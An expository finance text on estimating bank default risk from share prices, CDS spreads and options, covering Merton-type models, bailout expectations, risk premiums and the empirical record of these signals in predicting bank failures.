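In Merton's model, the probability of default is the probability that assets will be worth less than debts on a given day. This is much closer to hidden insolvency than to the credit event that triggers a CDS. An insolvent bank whose depositors kept their money there would count as a default in the model, although its CDS would pay nothing. But the model infers the value of the bank's assets from its share price, so it measures insolvency by shareholders' valuation, which includes the deposit franchise and any benefit to shareholders from government support.

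### A shortcut that fails for banks

Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, tested whether forecasters need to solve the equations at all. They kept the distance formula but replaced the difficult inputs with simple guesses. Assets are the market value of the shares plus the face value of the debts, and expected growth is the return on the shares over the past year. The asset volatility is a weighted average:

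- asset volatility = E / (E + F) × σE + F / (E + F) × (5% + 0.25 × σE)

A firm's assets belong to its shareholders and creditors, so the volatility of the assets depends on the volatility of both equity and debt. The term in the last bracket is a guess at the volatility of the debt. Bharath and Shumway admit that they chose the numbers in it somewhat arbitrarily.

The shortcut works surprisingly well for firms in general, and in tests it predicted defaults slightly better than the full model. For 80 firms in August 2000, its asset volatilities had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Moody's own, compared with 0.57 for those from the iterative loop. For an industrial firm with assets of 100, debts of 30 and a share volatility of 40%, the shortcut gives an asset volatility of 32.5%, compared with 28% from multiplying the share volatility by equity over assets. Either way, the firm is more than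 three standard deviations from default.

The result is very different for the bank with equity of 5. Keeping expected growth at 3%:

- asset volatility = 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × (5% + 15%) = 22%
- distance = (0.0513 + 0.03 − 0.0242) / 0.22 = 0.26
- probability of default = N(−0.26) = 40%

The shares contribute 3 percentage points of the 22%, and the guess about debt volatility contributes the other 19. A debt volatility of 20% is plausible for the bonds of a struggling company, but most of a bank's debts are deposits, which holders can withdraw at face value. An error in this guess matters much more for a bank than for an industrial firm, where it affects only a minor part of the total.

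The bank's share price also rules out an asset volatility of 22%. At that level, the option formula would value the shares at 11.3, with a volatility of 124%, but they are worth 5, with a volatility of 60%. The problem also affects banks with less volatile shares. If the share volatility were only 20%, the shortcut would still give a 24% chance of default within a year.

### Loans have capped gains

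Multiplying by equity over assets avoids this error, but the standard model has another that makes banks look too safe. Merton assumed that the value of a firm's assets can rise without limit and that their volatility is constant. Most of a bank's assets are loans, and the most a bank can receive on a loan is full repayment. The bank gains nothing extra if a borrower's house doubles in value, but it bears the loss if the house falls below the value of the debt and the borrower defaults.

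Nagel and Purnanandam rebuilt the model to account for this difference. They applied Merton's assumptions to the property that secures the loans. They then treated the loans as a claim on the property and the bank's shares as a claim on the loans, so the shares are an option on loans that already contain an option.

A small loan book shows how this changes the risk. Suppose all of a bank's borrowers are alike and together owe it 100 in five years. The bank's only claim is on their houses, whose value has a yearly volatility of 14%. The bank's own debts are 90, and interest rates and expected growth are both zero. In five years the bank will receive 100 or the value of the houses, whichever is less. The option formula gives that claim's value today and its volatility.

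| Value of houses | Value of loans | Volatility of loans | One-year distance, all debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.3 | 1.6% | 5.6 |
| 120 | 94.1 | 4.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 87.6 | 7.0% | −0.4 |

When the houses are worth 150, the borrowers will almost certainly repay, so small changes in house prices hardly affect the loans. A 20% fall in house prices from that level reduces the value of the loans by only 4%, but makes their volatility 2.6 times as high. An analyst who expected volatility to stay at 1.6% would predict a distance to default of 2.8 after such a fall, but the actual distance is 1.1.

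This error is present even before house prices fall. With the houses at 150, the standard formula gives a distance to default of 5.6 and a one-year default probability of about 1 in 90 million. Calculated directly from house prices, the probability is 0.4%. A year from now, when the loans have four years left, they will be worth less than 90 if the houses are worth less than about 103, which would take a fall of 32%, or 2.6 standard deviations.

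The shares also pay off differently from an ordinary call option. When the loans and the bank's debts fall due together, the shareholders get nothing if the houses are worth less than 90, all of any gain between 90 and 100, and nothing more above 100. Investors call this a mezzanine claim because it resembles a middle slice of a company's funding, which bears losses after the shares but before the safest debt. In good times the houses are worth more than 100, and the share price moves little. Someone using the standard model would take this as evidence that the assets are safe and will stay safe.

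### How large the error is

The full model has ten groups of borrowers, whose ten-year loans mature at different times. Some shocks affect every borrower and others only one, so a few loans go bad even in good years. The bank's debts fall due in five years. When a loan matures, the bank lends again at the original 66% of the property's current value. This removes any extra security built up during a boom, as happens when homeowners refinance to take out cash or new buyers borrow more to pay higher prices.

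Nagel and Purnanandam simulated banks in this model, then estimated the same banks' default risk as an analyst using Merton's model would. The results below are risk-neutral and cover five years.

| State of borrowers' property | True default probability | Merton estimate | True credit spread | Merton estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a large gain | 11% | 1% | 19 bp | 0 bp |
| No shock | 23% | 13% | 50 bp | 12 bp |
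| After a large loss | 49% | 57% | 139 bp | 150 bp |

The error nearly disappears, and even reverses, once property values have fallen far enough. At that point the bank effectively owns the houses, and its assets move as Merton assumed. The standard model is therefore least accurate before property values have fallen that far, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

The standard model's errors are larger for spreads than for default probabilities because it also overstates what creditors recover. When volatility is constant and low, a bank that defaults usually has assets worth only slightly less than its debts. In the modified model, volatility rises as the bank's assets lose value, so the shortfall can be much larger.

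The simulations assume that the modified model is true, so they can't show that it describes real banks. To test it on real banks, Nagel and Purnanandam fitted both models to the share prices and share volatilities of US commercial banks in each quarter from 1987 to 2016. Across 45,077 observations, the average five-year default probability was 14% in the standard model and 25% in the modified one. In 2006, shortly before the financial crisis, the average bank's probability was roughly 5% in the standard model and three times as high in the modified one. The corresponding credit spreads were about 5 and 40 basis points. From 2008 to 2010, the standard model's probabilities were sometimes higher than the modified model's.

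They then fitted the two models to data from the second quarter of 2006, when the average bank's share volatility was about 25%, and compared how the models would respond to the coming fall in property prices. Using the fall of about 20% in a national house price index, the standard model predicted that volatility would rise by 8 to 9 percentage points, and the modified model predicted a rise of 14 to 15. Actual volatility rose more than either model predicted. With a fall of 40%, close to what listed property companies experienced, the modified model's predictions were close to the actual figures, while the standard model's were still well below them. This supports the idea that bank assets become riskier as they lose value, although runs and forced sales also made shares more volatile in 2008, and neither model includes them.

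Even with accurate data, the standard model badly understates risk in good times because it assumes that today's volatility will last. Nagel and Purnanandam found this when they gave it the correct asset value and current asset volatility from their simulated banks, figures an examiner might obtain by valuing every loan. A table of past defaults doesn't solve the problem either, because two banks with the same standard distance can have different true risks, depending on whether their safety comes from low debts or high property values. In Nagel and Purnanandam's tests against actual cases of distress, the modified probabilities distinguished distressed banks from others better than the standard ones did.

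The modified model leaves out interest-rate risk, a serious omission for a bank with long-dated bonds, as well as cash shortages and government guarantees. Like every model in which asset values move smoothly, it is also of little use for predicting default in the next few weeks. The bank with equity of 5 has a one-month distance to default of 6.2, so the standard formula gives it practically no chance of defaulting within a month. But a bank can discover a large loss, or lose its depositors, in a few days.

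Probabilities from these models are also hard to compare with those from CDS spreads. Assuming the conventional 40% recovery, a spread of 40 basis points implies a five-year default probability of 3.3%. In the modified model, the same spread corresponds to a probability of about 15%, because most defaults in the model cost creditors little. Much of this gap comes from what each method counts as a default and how much it assumes creditors lose, so the gap does not necessarily mean that share and CDS traders disagree about the bank.

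### Daily estimates from shares and swaps

Nagel and Purnanandam had to choose plausible values for the riskiness of the borrowers' property, because their model was too slow to estimate them. Corvino, Maglione and Palazzo (2026), in *Real time risk dynamics in the financial sector*, simplified the model enough to estimate these values from market prices. They fixed how much collateral borrowers must provide when they renew a loan, and reduced the borrowers to two groups, one renewing before the bank's debts fall due and the other afterwards. These changes give formulas for the share price and CDS spreads that a computer can solve quickly.

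The study covers about 90 US banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms from 2003 to early 2023. For each firm, it uses five years of daily share prices and CDS spreads to estimate the volatility and growth of the borrowers' assets, their exposure to common shocks, and the size of the firm's loans and debts. It then holds these estimates fixed for a year and updates the asset values each day from the latest prices, using a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Each day's asset value therefore uses only information available by that day.

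The model gives a separate distance to default for each of two groups of borrowers, and Corvino and colleagues combined them into one. The median combined distance across firms fell in the 2008 crisis, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and in March 2023. They also counted the firms with distances in the lowest 5% of all daily values in the sample, and compared this count with one from a model that keeps asset volatility constant. The two counts were similar in 2008, 2011, 2012 and 2023. During long expansions, the constant-volatility model put almost no firms in that range while the new model still put some there, as Nagel and Purnanandam's argument predicts.

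That comparison takes its 5% threshold from the whole sample, which includes the fall in distances in 2008, so no one could have used the threshold as an alarm in 2006. More firms in the danger zone during an expansion could also mean more false alarms.

Some of the estimates are hard to reconcile with banks' balance sheets. Estimated volatility averages 62% for borrowers' assets, three times the 20% that Nagel and Purnanandam assumed, and 19% for the firms' own assets. The firms' estimated debts average 45% of the value of their assets, compared with about 90% at a typical US bank. If a bank had debts equal to 90% of its assets, due in one year, and asset volatility of 19%, its share volatility would be above 100%, far higher than for most bank shares in normal times. Insurers and other firms with less debt may explain part of the difference. But Corvino and colleagues estimate the debts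 from prices instead of taking them from accounts, and low debts with volatile assets can fit the same prices as high debts with stable assets. Changes in the estimated distance to default are therefore easier to trust than the estimated asset values and debts used to calculate it.

Adding CDS spreads gives the model direct information about default, which share prices lack. It also requires an assumption about recovery, here a fixed 50% loss, and limits the method to firms that have CDS. The sample peaked at 65 firms in 2013 and fell to 40 by the end of the study period, as trading in single-company CDS declined.

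## Rescue expectations, risk premiums and thin trading in bank prices

Two banks in equally bad condition can have very different CDS spreads. Sellers of protection charge less to insure a bank that they expect a government to save, and more when investors in general are afraid of losses. A rough formula separates these influences:

- spread = failure probability × (1 − rescue probability) × (1 − recovery rate) × risk-premium multiple

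The failure probability is the chance that, within a year, the bank will be unable to pay its debts without help. The rescue probability is the chance that a government would then protect its creditors. The multiple is what sellers charge divided by what they expect to pay out. At a multiple of 2, they charge $2 for every $1 of expected losses.

Suppose a bank has a 4% chance of failing, a 70% chance of a rescue if it does, a recovery rate of 40% and a risk-premium multiple of 2. Its spread is 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 2, or 144 basis points. If nobody expected a rescue, the spread would be 480 basis points. An alarm set at 300 would therefore flag the bank only if nobody expected a rescue, even though its chance of failing is the same in both cases.

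Dividing each spread by the 60% loss, as in the basic CDS formula, gives default probabilities of 2.4% and 8%. Neither matches the 4% chance of failure. In the first case, the expected rescue lowers the estimate by more than the risk premium raises it. In the second, only the risk premium affects the estimate, doubling it.

Many different banks could have a spread of 144 basis points. The table keeps the recovery rate at 40%.

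| Bank | Failure probability | Rescue probability | Multiple | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank above | 4% | 70% | 2 | 144 bp |
| Same bank, no rescue expected | 4% | 0% | 2 | 480 bp |
| Weaker bank, rescue more likely | 8% | 85% | 2 | 144 bp |
| Weaker bank, calmer investors | 8% | 70% | 1 | 144 bp |
| Sounder bank, no rescue expected | 1.2% | 0% | 2 | 144 bp |

A bank could move from the first row to the third without any change in its spread if its troubles made investors more certain that the government would step in.

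The formula treats its four parts as independent, but they probably are not. Governments are most likely to intervene when many banks are in trouble at once, which is also when investors most want protection. The defaults that governments allow would then tend to happen in calmer times, and sellers of protection need less extra pay to cover those defaults. So an expected rescue may lower the multiple as well as the chance of a payout.

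### Measuring the expectation of a rescue

An implicit guarantee exists only in investors' expectations, so researchers estimate its size by comparing two prices that a rescue would affect differently. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) uses put options, which pay the holder one dollar for each dollar that a share falls below an agreed strike price. An investor could insure against a crash in US financial shares by buying a put on each company or a single put on an index of the whole sector.

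An investor who holds one share in each of two banks, both trading at 100, can insure them with a separate put on each at a strike of 80 or with one put on the pair at a strike of 160. If one share falls to 60 and the other stays at 100, the separate puts pay 20 and the put on the pair pays nothing. If both fall to 60, either choice pays 40. The separate puts never pay less, so they cost more. The difference in cost should be small when bank shares rise and fall together.

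Bank shares moved together in the crisis, with the correlation among financial shares reaching 84% in September 2008. Yet the cost difference between the separate puts and the index put grew, from an average of 1.4 cents per dollar insured between January 2003 and July 2007 to 4.6 cents between August 2007 and June 2009. On 9 March 2009, the separate puts cost about 30 cents and the index put about 18. In other sectors, the average difference rose only from 2.4 to 3.3 cents.

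Kelly and colleagues concluded that investors expected the government to prevent a collapse of the whole sector, but not necessarily to save each bank. That expectation would reduce the value of the index put more than that of the separate puts. A general increase in fear can't explain the pattern, because it would have raised the price of the index put most. After allowing for changes in risk and for movements in other sectors, the cost difference grew by an average of 31% in the five days after announcements that made a bailout more likely, and shrank by 38% after announcements that made one less likely. No such difference appeared when technology shares crashed just as badly between 2000 and 2002, with no rescue in prospect.

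The researchers estimated the size of the guarantee by modelling it as a cap on the sector's total losses. In their model, the guarantee made crash insurance on the index 73% cheaper during the crisis and was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders. Both figures depend heavily on the model, as they acknowledge. When a crisis makes a bailout more likely, crash insurance can become cheaper while the danger grows, so its price can be a poor warning.

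The result also means that share prices reflect some expectation of rescue. Shareholders can benefit from a guarantee meant for creditors, partly because a bank close to bankruptcy loses value well before its equity reaches zero.

Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, looked for bailout expectations in the link between a firm's CDS spread and its share price. Creditors of a risky firm bear more of any fall in its asset value than creditors of a safe firm do, so a risky firm's CDS spread reacts more strongly when its shares fall.

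An expected rescue of creditors weakens this link. Suppose that without one, creditors would bear 20 cents of each dollar that the assets lose, and shareholders 80. If creditors have a 70% chance of a full rescue, their expected loss falls to 6 cents, while shareholders still lose 80. The ratio of creditors' to shareholders' losses drops from 0.25 to 0.075. The rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 was an extreme case. Over that weekend, the bank's five-year CDS spread fell by more than 350 basis points, while its share price fell by 90%.

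The study used weekly data on 31 large US financial firms from January 2004 to September 2010. It tested whether CDS spreads reacted more strongly to share prices when a firm looked riskier, using three measures of risk:

- the volatility implied by the firm's share options
- how much more volatility traders priced into options that pay after a large fall in the shares
- the firm's reliance on short-term debt, combined with the extra interest that financial firms were paying on such debt

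Before March 2008, the reaction grew clearly stronger with all three. After Lehman's bankruptcy that September, these effects were about 80% smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. If rescue expectations were the only cause of this drop, investors' estimate of the chance that creditors would get no help must also have fallen by about 80%. Other causes probably contributed, because the equivalent effects among 78 non-financial firms also shrank by 32% to 45%, though those effects remained statistically significant.

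The evidence on Bear Stearns is weaker. Hett and Schmidt found no significant change across the full sample after its rescue, and mixed results for the larger firms. Only investment banks showed a clear decline, and only on the two measures taken from options. A decline among these banks is plausible, since Bear Stearns was the first large investment bank to be rescued this way, but the result is based on four firms over a few months. The decline after Lehman suggests that letting one bank fail did not persuade creditors that rescues were over, and within weeks the government bailed out the insurer AIG and launched a rescue programme for the whole sector.

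Guarantees can also inflate the asset values that Merton's model infers from share prices. *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks* (Atkeson, d'Avernas and colleagues, 2018) splits the ratio of bank shares' market value to their book value into the value of the banking business and the value of government guarantees. The ratio was close to 1 until the 1990s, more than doubled between 1996 and 2007, and returned to about 1 after the crisis. The paper attributes much of this rise and fall to guarantees.

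Rescue expectations matter most for the largest banks. Forssbæck and Nielsen studied the subordinated debt of 123 US bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013. Spreads on this debt were higher at riskier banks, but a higher chance of a bailout weakened the relationship. When they removed the largest banks from the sample, this effect disappeared.

### Why sellers charge more than they expect to lose

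The risk-neutral default probability implied by a CDS spread usually exceeds the real probability because banks tend to default in recessions and financial crises, when investors have already lost money elsewhere and value an extra dollar most.

Suppose a recession comes in one year out of ten, and 40% of banks of a certain kind default in a recession and none in other years. Their average default rate is then 4% a year. Suppose also that investors will pay 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a recession next year, although its average payout is 10 cents. With interest rates at zero, a contract that pays $1 if one of these banks defaults costs 40% of 20 cents, or 8 cents. The risk-neutral probability of default is therefore 8%, twice the true rate, even if investors know the true rate exactly.

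The multiple is hard to correct for because it changes over time. Berndt, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, compared the premiums that sellers collected with their expected losses and found that the median risk premium per dollar of expected loss varied by more than a factor of ten. Risk premiums peaked in 2002, during the 2008–2009 crisis and in the second half of 2011. In bad times, the ratio rose more for borrowers with good credit ratings, a group that includes most large banks.

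The tenfold range in the risk premium would by itself change spreads less than tenfold, because sellers receive the premium "over and above" expected losses, in the words of the *Review of Finance*. The spread is therefore the expected loss multiplied by one plus the premium per dollar of expected loss. If that premium rises from $0.30 to $3, the multiple rises from 1.3 to 4. For the bank with a 4% failure probability and a 70% rescue probability, the spread would rise from 94 to 288 basis points without any change in the bank.

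A fixed alarm threshold flags far more borrowers in a panic. According to *How Does Low for Long Impact Credit Risk Premiums*, the median CDS spread reached 310 basis points shortly before the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to near zero in December 2008, so a threshold of 300 basis points would have flagged more than half of the borrowers. Comparing each bank with the median borrower removes much of the effect of general fear, but it can also hide a problem that affects all banks at once.

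### Thin trading and sellers who may not pay

Sellers of a rarely traded CDS may be unable to close out their position quickly, and they charge for this. In the formula, this charge is part of the multiple, where it is hard to separate from compensation for bearing default risk. A *Review of Finance* paper lists market liquidity, credit ratings and consumer sentiment among the factors that explain differences in credit risk premiums.

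Thin trading also makes a signal late or erratic. If nobody trades for a week, the last quote stays in the database while the bank's condition changes. When trading resumes, one small order can move the quote a long way. This concern arose over Deutsche Bank's credit default swaps in March 2023.

Some CDS series in Hett and Schmidt's data looked illiquid. They dropped every day on which a firm's spread was unchanged from the day before or had moved by more than 100 basis points. They also dropped spreads above 2,000 basis points, because they expected very little trading in the CDS of extremely distressed firms. These filters are sensible for a study of normal price movements, but a supervisor looking for early warnings can't use them, because a one-day jump of more than 100 basis points may be a sign of distress.

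The risk that a CDS seller will fail lowers spreads. Suppose a bank's CDS would trade at 480 basis points if the seller were certain to pay. If there is a 30% chance that the seller will have failed by the time the bank defaults, and a failed seller pays half of what it owes, the expected payout falls by 15%, and a buyer would pay 408 basis points. Spreads understate default risk the most when the whole sector is in danger.

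Thin trading and the risk of counterparty default are unlikely to explain the cost difference between bank and index options. Kelly and colleagues found that the difference remained large even at the least favourable quoted prices, and a clearing house with the highest credit rating guaranteed the contracts. This evidence doesn't cover CDS, most of which dealers traded privately at the time.

### Did the post-2008 reforms make large banks safer?

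After the crisis, regulators required banks to fund themselves with more equity. Among the six largest US banks, the average ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets rose from 8.4% to 13.3%. But such ratios have a poor record as warnings of failure. Lehman's was 11.6% shortly before it went bankrupt. In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, Sarin and Summers (2016) therefore asked whether market prices also showed that banks had become safer.

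More capital means less leverage, which should make a bank's shares less volatile. Before the crisis, the six banks' shares had an average volatility of 24.7%. Scaling this by the change in capital, 8.4 / 13.3, gives a predicted volatility of 15.6%. In 2015, it was 20.7%. Other measures had got worse:

| Average for the six largest US banks | Before the crisis | 2010–2015 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
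| CDS spread | 32 bp | 141 bp | 94 bp |
| Share volatility relative to the market | 1.55 | 1.78 | 1.71 |
| Option-implied chance that shares will be down by half in a year | 3.6% | 7.4% | 4.6% |

The last figure in the final row is for 2014, and the probabilities in that row are risk-neutral. CDS spreads rose even more at large banks outside the US, from 14 basis points to 104.

Sarin and Summers thought the main cause was a fall in franchise value, the worth of a bank's future profits. The banks had more book equity, but their shares traded at only about 1.1 times book value in 2015, down from 2.1 times before the crisis. The market value of equity had fallen from 14% to 10% of total assets, so a smaller percentage loss on assets would wipe it out.

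In a published comment on the paper, the economist Thomas Philippon checked whether riskier and less profitable banks could account for this decline. He valued a bank's shares as a stream of profits that ends if the bank defaults. He used CDS spreads as default probabilities, and their rise from 0.32% to 0.94% a year reduced predicted equity from 14% of assets to 13%. A fall in annual profits from 1.2% to 1.0% of assets reduced it further, to 11%. He also warned that a lower share value doesn't always mean more danger to the public. For example, a rule that makes banks hold low-yielding liquid assets would reduce profits while making a failure less damaging.

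Jeremy Bulow, another commentator, largely agreed with the paper and argued that the banks probably still had too little capital. As evidence that bank accounts had been unreliable, he noted that in 2008 three large commercial banks valued their commercial property assets at 91 to 96 cents on the dollar, while Lehman valued its at 85 cents and Morgan Stanley at 75. The assets may have differed in quality, but Bulow read the gap as the commercial banks' failure to recognise losses.

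Several critics objected to the comparison with the years before 2008. Julia Coronado and Alan Blinder pointed out that markets had badly underestimated bank risk then, so a return to those prices would not show that banks were safe. Sarin and Summers accepted that markets had probably been too optimistic, but said that volatility and beta (how much a share tends to move with the market) were high even compared with earlier periods. Roosevelt Forward's *Larry Summers Makes the Case for Higher Capital Requirements* disputed this, noting that the betas of four large banks had been falling since 2013 and were below their levels in the 1990s.

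Janet Yellen, then head of the Federal Reserve, suggested instead that CDS spreads might have risen because creditors no longer expected a bailout, even though the banks themselves were safer. Sarin and Summers replied that the option prices, which depend on losses to shareholders, also implied more risk. They also looked at preferred shares, which rank between debt and ordinary shares and had lost money in the crisis while governments protected creditors. Preferred shares issued before the crisis by three of the banks had fallen from about $25 to about $20, although lower interest rates should have raised their price.

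This reply is only partly convincing, because the work on crash insurance found that the guarantee had protected shareholders too. However, the guarantee affected options on individual banks less than options on the index, and Sarin and Summers used options on individual banks.

Later research supports Yellen's view that creditors had changed their expectations. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated that the largest US banks paid about 170% more to borrow in wholesale markets after the crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency. They attributed the increase to creditors' belief that a bailout had become less likely. Creditors could still be wrong about what a government would do. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail*, a note based on an earlier version of the research, cautioned that governments had yet to show they would impose losses on a major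 bank's creditors.

Yellen could be right about bailouts even if the banks are no safer. A 170% increase makes borrowing 2.7 times as expensive, close to the 2.9-fold rise in CDS spreads from 32 to 94 basis points, although the two figures cover different debts and periods. If the chance of a rescue was 70% before the crisis, it would have to fall to 19% to make expected losses 2.7 times as large. With those rescue chances, a 40% recovery rate and spreads at twice expected losses in both periods, the implied failure probability is 0.9% before the crisis and 1.0% in 2015.

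That conclusion depends on the multiple. If the multiple was only 1.3 in the calm years before the crisis, the earlier failure probability would be 1.4%, and the same two spreads would imply that the banks had become safer.

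## How well the signals predicted failure across many banks

Even a distorted signal may rank weak banks below strong ones. Researchers test this by collecting prices for many banks, recording which later fail, and counting how often the signal was right.

### Scoring an alarm

At a given threshold, an alarm's hit rate is the share of failing banks that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that it flags. The chance that a flagged bank will fail depends on both rates and on how common failure is.

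The table shows the results of three alarms, with invented rates, for the earlier case of 1,000 banks, 10 of which will fail within a year. The medium alarm flags 8 of the 10 failing banks and 99 of the other 990, so only 7.5% of its warnings are correct.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Banks flagged | Share of flagged banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 25 | 20% |
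| Medium | 80% | 10% | 107 | 7.5% |
| Loose | 90% | 25% | 257 | 3.5% |

The best threshold depends on what a supervisor would do in response to a warning. The medium alarm would be a poor reason to close a bank, but a supervisor who examined the 107 banks it flagged would reach 8 of the 10 that failed, with about a tenth of the visits needed to examine every bank.

A short formula shows how the result changes when failure is more or less common:

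- odds of failure after an alarm = odds before it × hit rate / false-alarm rate

The medium alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 8. In the example, the odds rise from 10:990 to 80:990, a probability of 7.5%.

Fewer than 1% of banks usually fail in a year. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) used the regulatory filings of all US commercial banks. On average, 0.5% of them failed within a year in 1985–1994 and 0.4% in 2005–2014, although both periods included a banking crisis. When failures are this rare, a flagged bank is much less likely to fail than one flagged in a sample with many failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, only 4% of the banks flagged by the medium alarm would fail. If a third of all the banks were about to fail, as in some crisis samples, 80% of the flagged banks would.

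A test also has to set a horizon, such as failure within a year. A longer horizon gives people more time to act and includes more failures, but a signal usually predicts distant failures less well. The false-alarm rate also depends on how often the price is checked. A healthy bank has one chance a year to cross the threshold in a study that uses annual prices, but about 250 when a supervisor checks prices daily.

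### How early each signal moved

Share prices should react to a bank's losses before credit spreads do, because shareholders gain or lose from every change in the value of the assets, while creditors lose only if the assets might fall below the debts. For example, in Merton's model with no interest or growth, if a bank with debts of 95 and an asset volatility of 3% sees its assets fall from 105 to 100, its one-year distance to default drops from 3.3 to 1.7. The fair spread on its debt rises only from almost zero to about 5 basis points. If the assets fall further to 97, the spread rises to 44 basis points.

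*Equity and Bond Market Signals as Leading Indicators of Bank Fragility* (Gropp, Vesala and Vulpes, 2006) found that, among banks in the European Union, the distance to default gave warnings 6 to 18 months ahead, while spreads on subordinated bonds were informative only shortly before trouble.

An earlier version of the study used monthly data from January 1991 to March 2001 on 84 banks with share prices and 59 with bond prices. No bank in the sample formally went bankrupt, so the researchers counted a bank as failed when the rating agency Fitch/IBCA cut its financial-strength grade, which ignores outside support, to C or below. This happened 25 times among the banks with share prices and 19 times among those with bond prices.

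The evidence for the distance to default was fairly weak. Its link with later downgrades passed only a lenient statistical test at 6, 12 and 18 months, and failed even that at 3 and 24 months. The researchers suspected that share volatility had fallen at some banks just before their downgrades, making those banks look safer.

Bond spreads passed stricter tests up to 18 months ahead, but only for banks that Fitch/IBCA did not expect a government to support. Fitch/IBCA expected government support for about 80% of the banks in the bond sample, and those banks' spreads had no detectable predictive power. The positive result comes from roughly a dozen banks. Outside the United Kingdom, every bank whose spread stayed above 98 basis points was downgraded during the period. Several British banks with equally high spreads were not, and the researchers could not explain why.

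CDS spreads also moved late before the 2008 crisis. Desai and colleagues found that spreads for the eight US banks in their sample that had CDS contracts were nearly flat until June 2007 and jumped in July. Short sellers had moved earlier. At banks that failed between 2008 and 2010, short interest, the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short, rose from 1.4% in March 2005 to 4.1% in March 2007. But it also rose from 1.1% to 2.9% across all the banks, and much of the increase was therefore a warning about the whole industry.

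Avino, Conlon and Cotter tested CDS spreads at 60 US and European banks in *Credit Default Swaps as Indicators of Bank Financial Distress*. They counted a bank as failed if a government nationalised it or bought new shares in it. By this definition, 31 of the banks failed between 2005 and 2012, including 20 in 2008.

The paper used the percentage change in each bank's five-year spread during one calendar year to predict failure in the next. Banks with larger increases were significantly more likely to fail. Changes over 12 months predicted failure better than changes over 3, 6 or 9 months. According to the paper, an increase of one standard deviation raised the probability of failure by 15% of its initial value, for example from 10% to 11.5%. That is a modest difference for a warning signal.

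Part of this relationship could come from timing, because spreads rose at most banks in 2007 and many banks failed in 2008. When Avino and colleagues subtracted the change in a general CDS index from each bank's change, the effect shrank from 15% to 9% but remained significant. So the spreads contained information about which banks were in most danger. Spreads predicted rescues even though a government share purchase is not in itself a credit event, probably because investors could not be sure a rescue would come.

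CDS spreads did not always add much information beyond share prices. In data for 2005 to 2008, changes in CDS spreads were no longer significant once the researchers included each bank's share volatility along with its accounts. Over the full period, changes in CDS spreads remained significant, and share volatility was only weakly significant.

### Failures that share prices missed

Among Japanese banks in the 1990s, a signal could work well at one bank and fail completely at another. Harada, Ito and Takahashi (2010), in *Is the Distance to Default a Good Measure in Predicting Bank Failures?*, calculated the distance to default of eight banks that failed between 1995 and 2003 and compared each with the average of five large regional banks that investors considered sound.

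| Bank | Six months before failure | Three months before | One month before | Gap to sound banks, one month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido Takushoku | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Long-Term Credit Bank | 0.4 | −2.3 | −3.3 | −3.8 |
| Hyogo | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Hanwa | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −4.3 |
| Nippon Credit Bank | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | +1.6 |
| Taiheiyo | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −2.4 |
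| Tokyo Sowa | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Ashikaga | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −1.1 |

Harada and colleagues judged that the distance to default had predicted the first four failures and missed the other four. They counted a failure as predicted if the distance had fallen gradually to a very low level before the news came out. This test involves some judgement. They counted Hyogo as a success and Taiheiyo as a miss, although both had a distance of 0.7 a month before failure, and Hyogo's had risen over the previous five months.

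A fixed threshold would also have worked poorly. One month before failure, only three of the eight banks had a distance below 0. Five had a distance below 1, but a threshold of 1 would have flagged the average sound bank in October 1997, when the sound banks' average distance was about 0.2, down from 3.1 in early 1996. Comparing each bank with the sound banks removes these swings and improves the result for Taiheiyo, but Nippon Credit Bank still looked safer than the sound banks.

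Nippon Credit Bank sold new shares to other institutions in 1997, and stock exchange guidelines barred the buyers from selling them for two years, which reduced selling pressure on the shares. Government inspectors also found both Nippon Credit Bank and Ashikaga insolvent. Harada and colleagues inferred that the banks had not disclosed important information, so investors missed the insolvencies because they did not know about the losses.

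Official capital ratios could also fail to signal that a bank was close to failure. Long-Term Credit Bank reported capital above 11% of its risk-weighted assets in March 1998. Its distance to default was below −2 by July, and the government took it over that October. A later version of the study, *Is the Distance to Default a good measure in predicting bank failures?* (Harada, Ito and Takahashi, 2013), concluded that the distance to default had tracked the decline of major failed banks better than traditional indicators did.

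### Did prices add anything to the accounts?

Correia, Luck and Verner could predict US failures well from a few figures in banks' public accounts, which sets a high standard for market signals to beat.

Ben-David and colleagues built a simple alarm from two accounting measures. One is equity divided by assets. The other, called the Z-score, is an accounting counterpart of the distance to default:

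- Z-score = (average return on assets + equity / assets) / standard deviation of the return on assets

One of the alarm's two measures is how many standard deviations a bank's quarterly profit would have to fall to use up its equity. The alarm flags a bank that is in the lowest tenth on both measures. In 2005–2014, it flagged about 2.7% of the quarterly observations. Flagged banks were 19.3 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years, compared with an average chance of 1.7%.

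These figures give a rough estimate of the alarm's accuracy, ignoring the study's adjustments for differences between banks. The alarm caught about a third of the failures and flagged about 2% of the observations not followed by a failure. About one flagged bank in five failed within three years. Low equity or a low Z-score alone was much less informative, adding 6 to 8 percentage points to the chance of failure.

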